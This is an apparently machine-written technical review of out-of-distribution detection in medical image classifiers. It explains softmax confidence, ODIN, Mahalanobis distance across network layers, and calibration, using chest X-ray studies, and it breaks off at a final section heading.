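# Out-of-distribution detection in medical image classifiers: the internal signals used and what clinicians can inspect

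## What an out-of-distribution detector reads inside a classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. In medicine the model is often an image classifier, a neural network that gives each image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "enlarged heart" or "no finding". An ordinary classifier labels every image, often with high confidence, even when the image is unlike its training data, as a child's X-ray, a scan from a new machine or a photograph of a cat might be. Nothing in the output shows that the label is unreliable. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes this as silent failure. An OOD detector is an extra computation that scores how unfamiliar an image is, so that a person can take over when the score is high.

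An out-of-distribution detector flags images unlike the classifier's training images, whether or not they show disease. A large tumour is in-distribution for a tumour classifier because its training images include many tumours. Detecting disease as a departure from healthy images is a different task, usually called anomaly detection.

### One X-ray, from pixels to probabilities

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 5,213 frontal chest X-rays, none showing a pacemaker or other support device. The two labels were cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and no finding. One version of the classifier used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network.

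An X-ray enters this network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 positions. Each layer slides small filters across the grid and produces one map per filter, recording where a certain pattern occurs and how strongly. Early layers detect basic patterns such as edges, shapes and colours. Later layers combine these into patterns that help to tell the labels apart. Near the end, the network averages each map down to a single number, which in ResNet18 leaves a list of 512 numbers called the image's features. Averaging removes location, so the features record that a pattern is present but not where.

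The last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, once for each label. The sums are the logits. They have no unit and can be negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities. With three labels and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose the X-ray classifier had a third label, fluid around the lung, and one image produced logits of 4 for enlarged heart, 1 for fluid and 0 for no finding. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.32. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The classifier predicts "enlarged heart" with a softmax confidence of 0.94.

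It is easy to read too much into that 0.94, because the probabilities add up to one for any image, leaving no share for "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between logits, so 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0 or −6, −9 and −10. The probabilities therefore omit any information about the image that the overall level of the logits might have contained.

### Where a detector can take its reading

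The simplest detector uses the classifier's last number, softmax confidence, and treats a low value as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Other detectors use the logits, one step earlier. They can take the largest logit (4 in the example) or combine all the logits into an energy score, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards. Detectors can also use the features, one step before the logits, and measure how far the image's 512 numbers lie from those of the training images. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the training images vary in each direction. The distance can also be measured on features from before the final list. Anthony and colleagues tried 66 different points in ResNet18, each of which gives a separate detector.

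A newer kind of signal is based on how relevant each neuron is to the classifier's output. *NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) computes this relevance across the feature layer, then measures how far the resulting pattern is from the typical pattern for each class.

Many detectors combine these sources. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks. Nine use probabilities or logits, six use only features, and nine use both. All 24 are post-hoc, meaning a hospital could add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

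Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to this whole family of methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that low confidence means no label clearly outscored the others, and a large feature distance means the features are unusual, but neither means that the image comes from outside the training distribution. A borderline heart on an ordinary X-ray, for example, produces low confidence. Conversely, an unfamiliar object can have ordinary features, because training favours only features that separate the labels. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance was larger for a dog than for an in-distribution photograph only 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

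Li and colleagues also tested how much of this is fixable. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they fitted a linear separator to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which is information no real detector has. On the harder sets, even this separator could not cleanly distinguish the two. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible separator might do better. But the basic point seems right for medical images too. A network trained only to judge heart size may carry very little information about a broken rib.

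### Detectors that never touch the classifier

A separate detector can instead take only the image as input. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the reconstruction serves as the score. Diffusion models work similarly, but they add noise to the image and then remove it.

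A separate detector avoids the dogs-and-cats problem because its features do not depend on what the classifier needed to learn. For the same reason, its score does not show whether something unusual in an image affects the diagnosis. It can also miss unfamiliar diseases. Hong and colleagues describe a benchmark in which autoencoders did well at detecting images of the wrong type or of poor quality but failed on new diseases.

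One advantage of rebuilding the image is that a clinician can compare the original with the copy and see where they differ. Not every separate detector allows this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) presents a faster method that skips the rebuilding, but states in its conclusion that the score covers the whole image and cannot localise an anomaly.

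Some filtering tasks may need only a simpler method. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) concerns a filter that separates photographs of the back of the eye from all other images before a diagnostic system runs. Its premise is that classical machine learning might match deep learning on such an easy task while requiring less computation and being easier to interpret.

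### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers usually sort unfamiliar images by what has changed. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the set of diagnoses stays the same. For example, an X-ray may have poor contrast, come from another hospital, or show a child when all the training images showed adults. Under semantic shift, the image shows a class that was absent from training, such as a rare skin disease.

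Covariate shift is a broad category. Hong and colleagues consider a chest X-ray classifier given two images of patients with the same lung condition, one a low-contrast X-ray and the other a CT slice. Both count as covariate shift because the condition is one of the diagnoses the classifier can give. The classifier might well get the X-ray right, but its answer for the CT slice is meaningless. They therefore add a third category, contextual shift, for the wrong type of image or the wrong part of the body.

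A second pair of terms sorts OOD images into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from the training images, and far-OOD, which are easy to tell from them. For a classifier that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI, Gutbrod and colleagues use brains with strokes or tumours as near-OOD, and hearts and abdomens as far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on general image recognition, instead defines near-OOD images as differing from the training images only in class, and far-OOD images as differing in both class and appearance.

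These schemes classify some real cases differently. One example is a CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease given to the same MRI classifier. Hong and colleagues would call this contextual shift. Gutbrod and colleagues classify such scans as near-OOD, though they acknowledge that the labels have technically not changed. *COOkeD* treats an image as in-distribution unless its class is new, so by its rule the scan would not be OOD.

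Researchers disagree about which changes a classifier should be able to handle. Some hold that a good classifier should cope with any change in appearance, so a detector should flag only new classes. Anthony and colleagues reply that some changes hide or remove the cues a diagnosis depends on, and that a detector should still flag an image the classifier labels correctly by coincidence. Their argument is the better one for hospitals, because privacy rules make it impractical to collect training images covering every artefact. They also explain that no formula can settle the question, because a fixed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images would presuppose a perfect OOD detector. Each study therefore has to set its own boundary, and a result means little to readers who don't know where that boundary is.

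### From a score to a flag

Every detector gives each image a single score, s, with higher scores meaning less familiar images. For softmax confidence, s can be one minus the confidence, so the X-ray above scores 0.06. Someone chooses a threshold τ, and the software flags the image if s > τ. Usually, τ is set so that about 95% of a held-back set of familiar images pass.

By design, the threshold flags about 5% of familiar images. If a department takes 200 chest X-rays a day and two are unfamiliar, the detector will wrongly flag about ten of the other 198. Even if it catches both unfamiliar images, about ten of its twelve flags will be false alarms.

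Research on OOD detection often reports two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD image scores as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to score in-distribution images as more unfamiliar than OOD images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as in-distribution when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better.

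Suppose 20 familiar images have scores of 1 to 20, and four unfamiliar ones have scores of 8.5, 15.5, 25 and 30. Pairing each unfamiliar image with each familiar one gives 80 pairs. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in 8, 15, 20 and 20 of them, or 63 in total, so the AUROC is 79%. To accept 95% of the familiar images, the threshold must be 19. Two of the four unfamiliar images score below that, so the detector misses half of them (an FPR95 of 50%) despite its AUROC of 79%.

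Published figures also tend to show best-case performance. Anthony and colleagues report the setting that worked best for each type of artefact. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned their detectors on samples from the same near-OOD collections they used for testing. Both choices allow a fair comparison between methods, but a hospital cannot tune a detector for an artefact it has not yet encountered.

### Four questions to ask of a flag

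Clinicians need more than accuracy from a detector, so the cases below also assess each one on four questions. These questions are this report's own, not a published standard.

1. Is the number in terms a clinician knows? A probability at least looks familiar. A distance across 512 features has no clinical unit.
2. Can it point to a place in the image?
3. Can it show what familiar images look like, for instance by bringing up the closest training X-rays?
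4. Can the clinician confirm or refute the flag by looking? A pacemaker is plain to see. A slight change in a scanner's noise may not be.

The four questions are about understanding an individual flag, which is different from understanding the formula behind it. Someone can learn softmax in a few minutes and still not know why a particular X-ray scored 0.55. The image might be blurred, the heart might be borderline, or there might be a device in the chest. A radiologist who has never heard of a Mahalanobis distance can still handle a flag that comes with an arrow pointing to a pacemaker.

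Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues argue in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) that most detectors rely on internal signals that are hard to interpret, and they try to build one from parts that a doctor could name. They break a network's features into a larger set of components, only a few of which are active for any one image. The detector shifts an image's features slightly towards the components typical of its predicted class and measures how much the logit changes. The logit should barely change for a familiar image, whose features already align with those components. To check the components, they gave one clinical expert clusters of images that activated the same component, without revealing the labels. The expert found shared content, such as bile or the opening of the pylorus (the stomach's outlet), and picked out unfamiliar images that lacked it. This is encouraging on the third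 question, though it rests on a single expert who was describing clusters, not deciding whether to believe a flag. On retinal scans the method reached an AUROC of 93.67%, ahead of the 12 other detectors in the comparison, but on images of the digestive tract it reached only 79.58%, against 84.10% for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

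## Softmax confidence: unfamiliar diseases in chest X-rays

Softmax confidence is the easiest signal to try, because the classifier already computes it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It works if the classifier's top probability tends to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so only the order of the scores matters. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

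There is some reason to expect softmax confidence to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Training pushes the logits of familiar images apart so that one label's logit is clearly the highest. The model has had no such training on images that fit none of the labels, so their logits may stay closer together. This is not guaranteed, because a white patch that resembles the typical pattern for one label can raise that label's logit, whatever the patch really is.

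### Two classifiers and the diseases missing from their training

Berger, Paschali and colleagues compared how well such detectors work on everyday photographs and on X-rays in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). For the photograph test, they trained a network on small images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, then showed it images of house numbers. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 93.9%.

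For the medical test, Berger and colleagues took X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford, and trained two classifiers with two labels each. One separated cardiomegaly from pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and its unfamiliar images showed fractures. The other separated lung opacity (a whitish area in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and its unfamiliar images showed fractures or pneumonia. They left out X-rays with both a familiar and an unfamiliar finding. The test is close to pure semantic shift, since all the images come from one collection and only the disease is new.

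The table gives the AUROC on X-rays for softmax confidence and three variants of it, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | Cardiomegaly or pneumothorax, tested on fractures | Lung opacity or pleural effusion, tested on fractures and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| ODIN | 84.1% | 86.2% |
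| ODIN, perturbation only | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| ODIN, temperature only | 67.8% | 44.4% |

An AUROC of 45.8% means that, more often than not, the classifier is more confident about the disease it was never trained on. Reversing the score, so that high confidence marks an image as unfamiliar, would raise the AUROC to only 54.2%. The same reversal would lower the cardiomegaly classifier's AUROC from 67.8% to 32.2%, and a hospital cannot know in advance whether reversing the score would help or hurt.

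Two things probably contribute to the 45.8%. The opacity classifier was right on only 75.8% of familiar X-rays, compared with 88.8% for the cardiomegaly classifier, so many familiar images were presumably borderline and received low confidence scores. In addition, pneumonia often appears as an opacity on an X-ray, so a confident "lung opacity" is a reasonable answer for such an image.

Other confident answers are clearly wrong and can harm patients besides the one in the image. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) describes software that decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first. If the software moves unsuitable images to the front because of false, confident findings, a patient with a real pneumothorax waits longer.

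### Averaging several answers

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training. The software runs the same X-ray through the network several times with different neurons off, averages the probabilities, and then takes the highest. A deep ensemble instead averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained with different random starting weights and a different order of training images.

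If three networks give "enlarged heart" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the average is 0.70, so the disagreement lowers the confidence. Ideally, networks will agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

On these X-rays, averaging mostly didn't help. It added two or three points for the cardiomegaly classifier. For the opacity classifier, Monte Carlo dropout only raised detection to about the level of guessing, and the ensemble did slightly worse than a single network. Later results were no better. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested detectors on pacemakers in chest X-rays. With a ResNet18 classifier, softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout both reached 58.4%, and an ensemble of three networks reached 59.7%.

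A likely reason is that the networks in an ensemble all learn from the same images and labels, so they can make the same mistake. If all three networks assign 0.95 to "pneumothorax" for an X-ray that shows a fracture, the average is still 0.95. The computation needed to train the ensemble and to analyze each X-ray also grows in proportion to the number of networks.

### ODIN: nudging the image first

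ODIN comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It too uses the top probability, but it alters the image slightly before taking the reading. In Berger and colleagues' version the steps are:

1. Run the image through the classifier and note the top label.
2. Work out, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise that label's probability.
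3. Shift every pixel by the same tiny amount, ε, in the direction that raises it.
4. Run the altered image through the classifier, and divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax.
5. Take the highest probability as the score, and flag the image if it is low.

If S(x) is the top probability for image x, the altered image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x))

where ∇ₓ stands for the sensitivity to each pixel. It may seem odd to look for unfamiliar images by making the classifier surer of all of them. The method depends on some images gaining more than others. For a small ε,

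log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + ε · G

where G is the sum of the sensitivities over all pixels, ignoring their signs. Liang and colleagues found that G tends to be larger for familiar images. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both start at a confidence of 0.80, with G equal to 200 and 50, and ε is 0.001. The familiar image rises to about 0.98 and the unfamiliar one to about 0.84. Two images that softmax confidence could not tell apart now have different scores.

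Liang and colleagues found that G is larger for familiar images, but they measured this on everyday photographs and don't fully explain it, so it might not have held for X-rays. It apparently did in Berger and colleagues' tests, where ODIN reached 84.1% and 86.2%. ODIN did less well in later medical tests, scoring 66.1% on Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemakers, even with settings tuned on unfamiliar images, and averaging 54.2% on Gutbrod and colleagues' near-OOD sets. It still beat softmax confidence in both, though by only a point in the second, and the best feature-based detectors beat ODIN.

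The table also shows that the perturbation did all the work. Temperature alone could hardly have helped, because each X-ray classifier had only two labels. With two labels, the confidence depends on a single number, the gap d between the higher logit and the lower one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

With two labels, a larger gap between their scores gives a higher confidence at any temperature, so changing the temperature cannot change the order of the images, and the AUROC should stay the same. The small drop from 45.8% to 44.4% presumably comes from rounding in the computation. With ten labels there are nine gaps, and temperature changes how much each one affects the confidence, so the order can change. On the everyday photographs, changing the temperature alone raised the AUROC slightly, from 93.9% to 95.1%.

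### Why temperature matters for the threshold

The nudge pushes every image towards its top label, familiar or not. Berger and colleagues found that it made their cardiomegaly classifier very confident in every prediction. AUROC doesn't show this, because it treats scores of 0.9999 and 0.9997 as being as well separated as 0.9 and 0.7. But someone has to choose a threshold to use the detector, which is harder when the scores are so close together.

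For example, two nudged X-rays with logit gaps of 12 and 8 would both have a confidence that rounds to 100% at a temperature of 1, but 92% and 83% at a temperature of 5. At 1,000, the value Liang and colleagues favoured for everyday photographs, both would be within half a percentage point of 50%. Berger and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. The classifier was underconfident at 1,000, and at 5 its confidence matched its accuracy again, while the AUROC stayed the same throughout.

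Every threshold at a temperature of 5 has an exact equivalent at a temperature of 1. But the equivalent of 0.87 is about 0.99993, where tiny changes in the scores would decide which patients' images are flagged.

### Calibration when the hospital changes

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the X-rays it labels with 80% confidence are labeled correctly. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a group of 100 predictions has an average confidence of 90% and 82 are correct, its gap is eight percentage points. Developers usually correct poor calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by T. ODIN does the same, but in temperature scaling developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy more closely on a held-back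 set of familiar images.

Softmax confidence can be a poor OOD detector even when a classifier is well calibrated. Berger and colleagues' cardiomegaly classifier was reasonably well calibrated before any adjustment, but its softmax confidence detected fractures with an AUROC of only 67.8%. If an X-ray shows a fracture and neither of the classifier's two labels applies, no confidence percentage can be correct. Calibration makes sense only when one of the labels is correct, as when a classifier moves to a new hospital but the diagnoses stay the same.

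Recent studies suggest that calibration often fails even when a network is only moved to a new hospital. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. The networks were slightly underconfident on the CheXpert images used for calibration, so the fitted temperatures were all below 1, which raises confidence. At the new hospital, the average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and disease, including from 83.3% to 86.4% for pneumothorax with ResNet-50. The calibration error barely changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed this increase.

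Once the fitted temperatures were below 1, confidence was certain to rise in all four cases, because a temperature below 1 makes every prediction more confident, right or wrong. The temperatures were also fitted on only 202 X-rays. Still, the correction is a practical problem because it made the networks more confident at a hospital where their diagnoses were less accurate.

A hospital also can't safely choose a calibration method by trying several on its own images. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven calibration methods for classifiers that match medical images to written descriptions, first on familiar data and then on data from other sources. Across 30 such comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.06, and no single correlation was significantly positive. Each comparison is a weak test because it covers only seven methods,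 but that doesn't easily explain an average so close to zero.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and tested them under real changes such as a new scanner or stain. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated on the changed images than single networks. So were classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad image collections. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the images used for calibration helped single networks, but sometimes made their calibration on familiar images worse. An ensemble may therefore be worth the extra computation for a hospital that wants better-calibrated percentages for known diseases, even though ensembles did little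 to reveal unknown ones in Berger and colleagues' tests.

### What a clinician can check

A percentage is the only form of OOD score already familiar to doctors, which makes it easier to misread. A doctor who reads "pneumothorax, 96%" may well assume that the software was trained on similar images. The figure only compares the available labels, so it is weak evidence of whether the image resembles the training data. ODIN's percentage is even harder to interpret, because it is calculated from an altered image using a temperature that someone chose.

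Softmax confidence is a single number for the whole image, so a clinician cannot use it to locate a fracture. A saliency map highlights the pixels that counted most towards a label, but it may not help a clinician recognise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues made such maps for one network's confident pneumothorax predictions. In all eight false alarms, the map highlighted the same upper part of the lung as in most of the correct detections, and the two sets of maps were indistinguishable by eye. Clinicians also cannot use the softmax score to find familiar X-rays for comparison, because it contains no link to the training images.

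The only remaining option is to look at the X-ray itself. A radiologist can often see a fracture, but low confidence doesn't indicate that they should look for one. If the classifier assigns 96% confidence to an X-ray with a fracture, the image isn't flagged at all.

An out-of-distribution flag is easiest to confirm when the image is plainly unlike the training data. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) still uses softmax confidence in a chest X-ray system, alongside an energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. It tests these scores on X-rays of other parts of the body, which a radiologist would recognise at a glance, and not on unfamiliar chest diseases.

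## Distance in feature space: pacemakers in chest X-rays

The Mahalanobis distance is computed from a classifier's features, whereas softmax confidence compares only the labels. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the distance as a detector, and Anthony and Kamnitsas tested it on X-rays with pacemakers in 2023. They found that the same formula could be nearly useless or fairly good, depending on which layer the features came from.

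### From feature maps to a distance

For every training image, the software averages each of a layer's maps to get the features at that layer, written z. For each class k it then works out the average, μₖ, and a table called the covariance matrix, Vₖ:

μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ zᵢ

Vₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

Both sums run over the Nₖ training images in the class. The diagonal of Vₖ holds each feature's variance (its standard deviation squared), and the other entries show which features tend to rise and fall together. For a new image x, the squared distance from class k is

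dₖ(x) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Vₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The OOD score is the smallest of these values, so it measures the distance to the nearest class.

An example with two features shows what Vₖ⁻¹ does. Suppose the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image 4 units from the class average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 4²/1² = 16. If it is 4 units away on only the second feature, the squared distance is 4²/5² = 0.64, because familiar images often differ by that much on that feature. The straight-line distance is 4 in both cases. Because of this weighting, the method can miss an artefact that mainly shifts a highly variable feature, as it does with some ink on skin photographs.

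The distance also depends on how the features are correlated. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, an image 2 units above average on both has a squared distance of about 4.2. An image 2 units above average on one and 2 below on the other has a squared distance of 80. Neither value is odd by itself, but in the training images one feature is rarely high when the other is low.

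Lee and colleagues justified the method by linking it to softmax. If each class's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities take the same form as softmax. These probabilities depend on the differences between an image's squared distances to the classes, and leave out how far it is from all of them. In a layer with 512 features, training images have an average squared distance of 512 from their own class average. An image with squared distances of 900 from one class and 950 from the other is far from both, but if the classes are of equal size, the odds in favour of the nearer one are exp((950 − 900)/2), or about 72 billion to one.

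Guglielmo and Masana (2025) point out in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* that real features may not be Gaussian. Anthony and Kamnitsas drop the shared covariance matrix and estimate a separate one for each class. With 512 features, each class's matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which are hard to estimate from a small set of images.

### Pacemakers and an unseen sex

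CheXpert has a label for support devices, but Anthony and Kamnitsas judged it inadequate and wanted to separate pacemakers from catheters and other lines. They sorted half of the frontal scans by hand into scans with no device, some device, a definite pacemaker, or an unclear finding.

They then trained classifiers on device-free scans to detect pleural effusion, and used scans with pacemakers as the unfamiliar images. In a separate test, they trained only on men's device-free scans and used women's as the unfamiliar images. This second test is a useful example of a change that affects the whole chest and doesn't appear as an object, even though hospitals don't need a detector to learn a patient's sex.

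The table gives the AUROC for ResNet18 and for VGG16, another standard network, averaged over five splits of the data. A module is a single operation in the network, and the researchers measured the distance after each one.

| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Unseen sex, ResNet18 | Unseen sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
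| Distances from several layers, added | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Distance at the best single layer | 75.1% (module 51) | 76.4% (module 40) | 72.2% (module 44) | 76.3% (module 43) |

The distance is usually measured at the last hidden layer, where it did slightly worse than softmax confidence in all four columns. By that layer, a network trained to recognise fluid has probably discarded much of the information it doesn't need for the task. The same distance reached 72% to 76% when measured earlier in the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that the habit of using the last layer has hidden the method's potential.

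The pacemaker may not account for all of the 75.1%. People with pacemakers tend to be older and often have enlarged hearts, so their X-rays differ in other ways, and a single distance can't separate those differences from the pacemaker. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers avoided this problem by pasting grey squares onto held-back X-rays, so that the square was the only change. Larger squares were easier to detect, the early layers did best, and the last hidden layer again did poorly.

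The last layer can work well in other settings. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) used features from a general-purpose network not retrained on medical images. Last-layer distance separated children's chest X-rays from adults' with an AUROC of 93.1%, against 71.6% for softmax confidence. This is an easier test, because a child's whole chest looks different and the two groups came from different datasets. But a network that was not trained for one specific diagnosis may also keep more of the information a detector needs.

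Di Salvo and colleagues also rescaled each image's feature vector to the same length before measuring the distance. This step comes from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which shows that without rescaling, the distance depends strongly on the vector's length, so unfamiliar images with short feature vectors can be mistaken for familiar ones.

### Why the best layer is an oracle

Anthony and Kamnitsas found module 51 by calculating the AUROC at every module, using X-rays they already knew to contain pacemakers. They call the result an oracle, meaning an upper bound that depends on having these labels. A hospital would need its own labelled collection of pacemaker X-rays to rank the modules this way, and with that collection it could simply train a network to spot pacemakers.

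An oracle, which uses the test answers, can perform much better than a usable method. Guglielmo and Masana computed an energy score at every layer of a network trained on small everyday photographs. On far-OOD images, an oracle that picked the best hidden layer for each test set averaged 96.0%, compared with 91.2% for the logits. At some layers the score ran in the wrong direction, and the oracle used the answers to reverse it. When they combined all the layers without the answers, the best of three methods reached 89.0%, worse than the logits alone.

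Reasoning about what each layer responds to does not reliably identify the best one to use. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so a foreign object should show up there. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024), chose an early layer on this basis for rulers in skin photographs, and the distance easily beat softmax confidence. The same reasoning fails for pacemakers, even though they are metal objects with sharp edges. In ResNet18, the first of the network's four main parts gave 61.9%, and the last gave 76.1%.

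The order of the best layers also differs between networks. In ResNet18, the best layer for detecting an unseen sex comes before the best layer for detecting pacemakers, but in VGG16 it comes after. The choice of layer can even change a study's conclusion. Anthony and colleagues found red ink easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers of a skin classifier, but at some layers the difference disappeared.

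Features from one middle layer may be enough to detect images that are plainly wrong. In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect emphysema and compared five of its layers. The middle layer separated frontal chest X-rays from side views, other body parts and badly taken scans with an AUROC of 99%, against 80% for softmax confidence. The familiar and unfamiliar images came from different sources, which may have made the task easier. Many of the familiar scans that were wrongly flagged were poorly framed or contained artefacts or foreign objects. Some of these false alarms would have counted as correct detections if the test had been for foreign objects.

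In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) try to choose layers using only familiar images. Their detector matches images to written descriptions and keeps the combination of layers whose scores for familiar images cluster most tightly. That clustering doesn't show how unfamiliar images will score. The method raised one model's AUROC on near-OOD brain scans from 55.2% to 100%, but lowered another model's AUROC on near-OOD tissue slides from 52.7% to 36.4%.

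### Combining the layers

Lee and colleagues avoided choosing one layer by adding up the distances from several:

s(x) = Σ αₗ sₗ(x)

Here sₗ is the distance score at layer l and αₗ is its weight. They fitted the weights on validation images with logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups. A layer that doesn't help separate the groups gets a weight near zero.

The weights then depend on the examples used to fit them. Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted weights for grey squares and for white rings on X-rays, and found that the best weights for one artefact worsened detection of the other. The sums in the table above avoid this by giving every layer a weight of 1. But average squared distance grows with the number of features, so a layer with 512 features can outweigh one with 64. This may partly explain why removing the last hidden layer raised the pacemaker result from 64.5%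 to 71.4%.

Their alternative, multi-branch Mahalanobis, splits the network into four parts at the points where its maps shrink. Within each part, it puts the distances on a common scale before adding them:

branch score = Σ (sₗ − mₗ) / tₗ

where mₗ and tₗ are the mean and standard deviation of the training images' scores at module l. Suppose one module typically scores 64, with a standard deviation of 12, and another scores 512, with a standard deviation of 40. An image that scores 100 and 472 has a raw sum of 572, slightly below the typical 576, so it looks ordinary. On the common scale its scores are 3 and −1, which add up to 2, well above the typical total of zero.

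The system flags an image if any branch exceeds its own threshold. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on pacemakers and an unseen sex together, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar images flagged. The four branches reached 71.4%, against 68.1% for a single sum with optimised weights. They chose the four thresholds that worked best on these same two shifts, so 71.4% is another upper bound.

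Using four detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each accepted 95% of familiar images and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 19% of familiar images. To keep the total at 5%, each could flag only about 1.3%. In practice the detectors' errors probably overlap, which would make the increase smaller, but a hospital would still have to set the four thresholds together.

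Simple averaging across layers has worked well in some other settings, but not all. In *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) took networks that outline brain tumours and tested them on 20 kinds of unfamiliar scan. For one version of the Mahalanobis distance, averaging over all layers raised the overall AUROC from 79% to 86%. For scans with an unfamiliar diagnosis or no diagnosis, the single-layer distance had an AUROC of 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and averaging raised it to only 58%.

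Recent work has moved towards joining features from different layers before measuring distance. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) average the maps from early to late layers, scale each layer's list of values to the same length and join the lists into one. They reduce this to the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, calculate a Mahalanobis distance there, and multiply it by a measure of how much of the image's features those directions fail to capture. The method needs no unfamiliar images for tuning. Across three medical tasks it averaged 94.9%, against 83.5% for the ordinary last-layer distance.

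Lee and colleagues' weighted sum scored even higher on those medical tasks, at 98.4%, but it was calibrated on unfamiliar images. The same approach fell to 54.4% on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues found that the fitted weights favoured early layers for some tissue-slide shifts, middle layers for surgical video and later layers for everyday photographs. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) also reports that no single set of layers works well across datasets. The joined features look like the safer choice for a hospital that can't predict which artefact it will encounter next, although Krumpl and colleagues did not test them on pacemakers.

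### What a clinician can check

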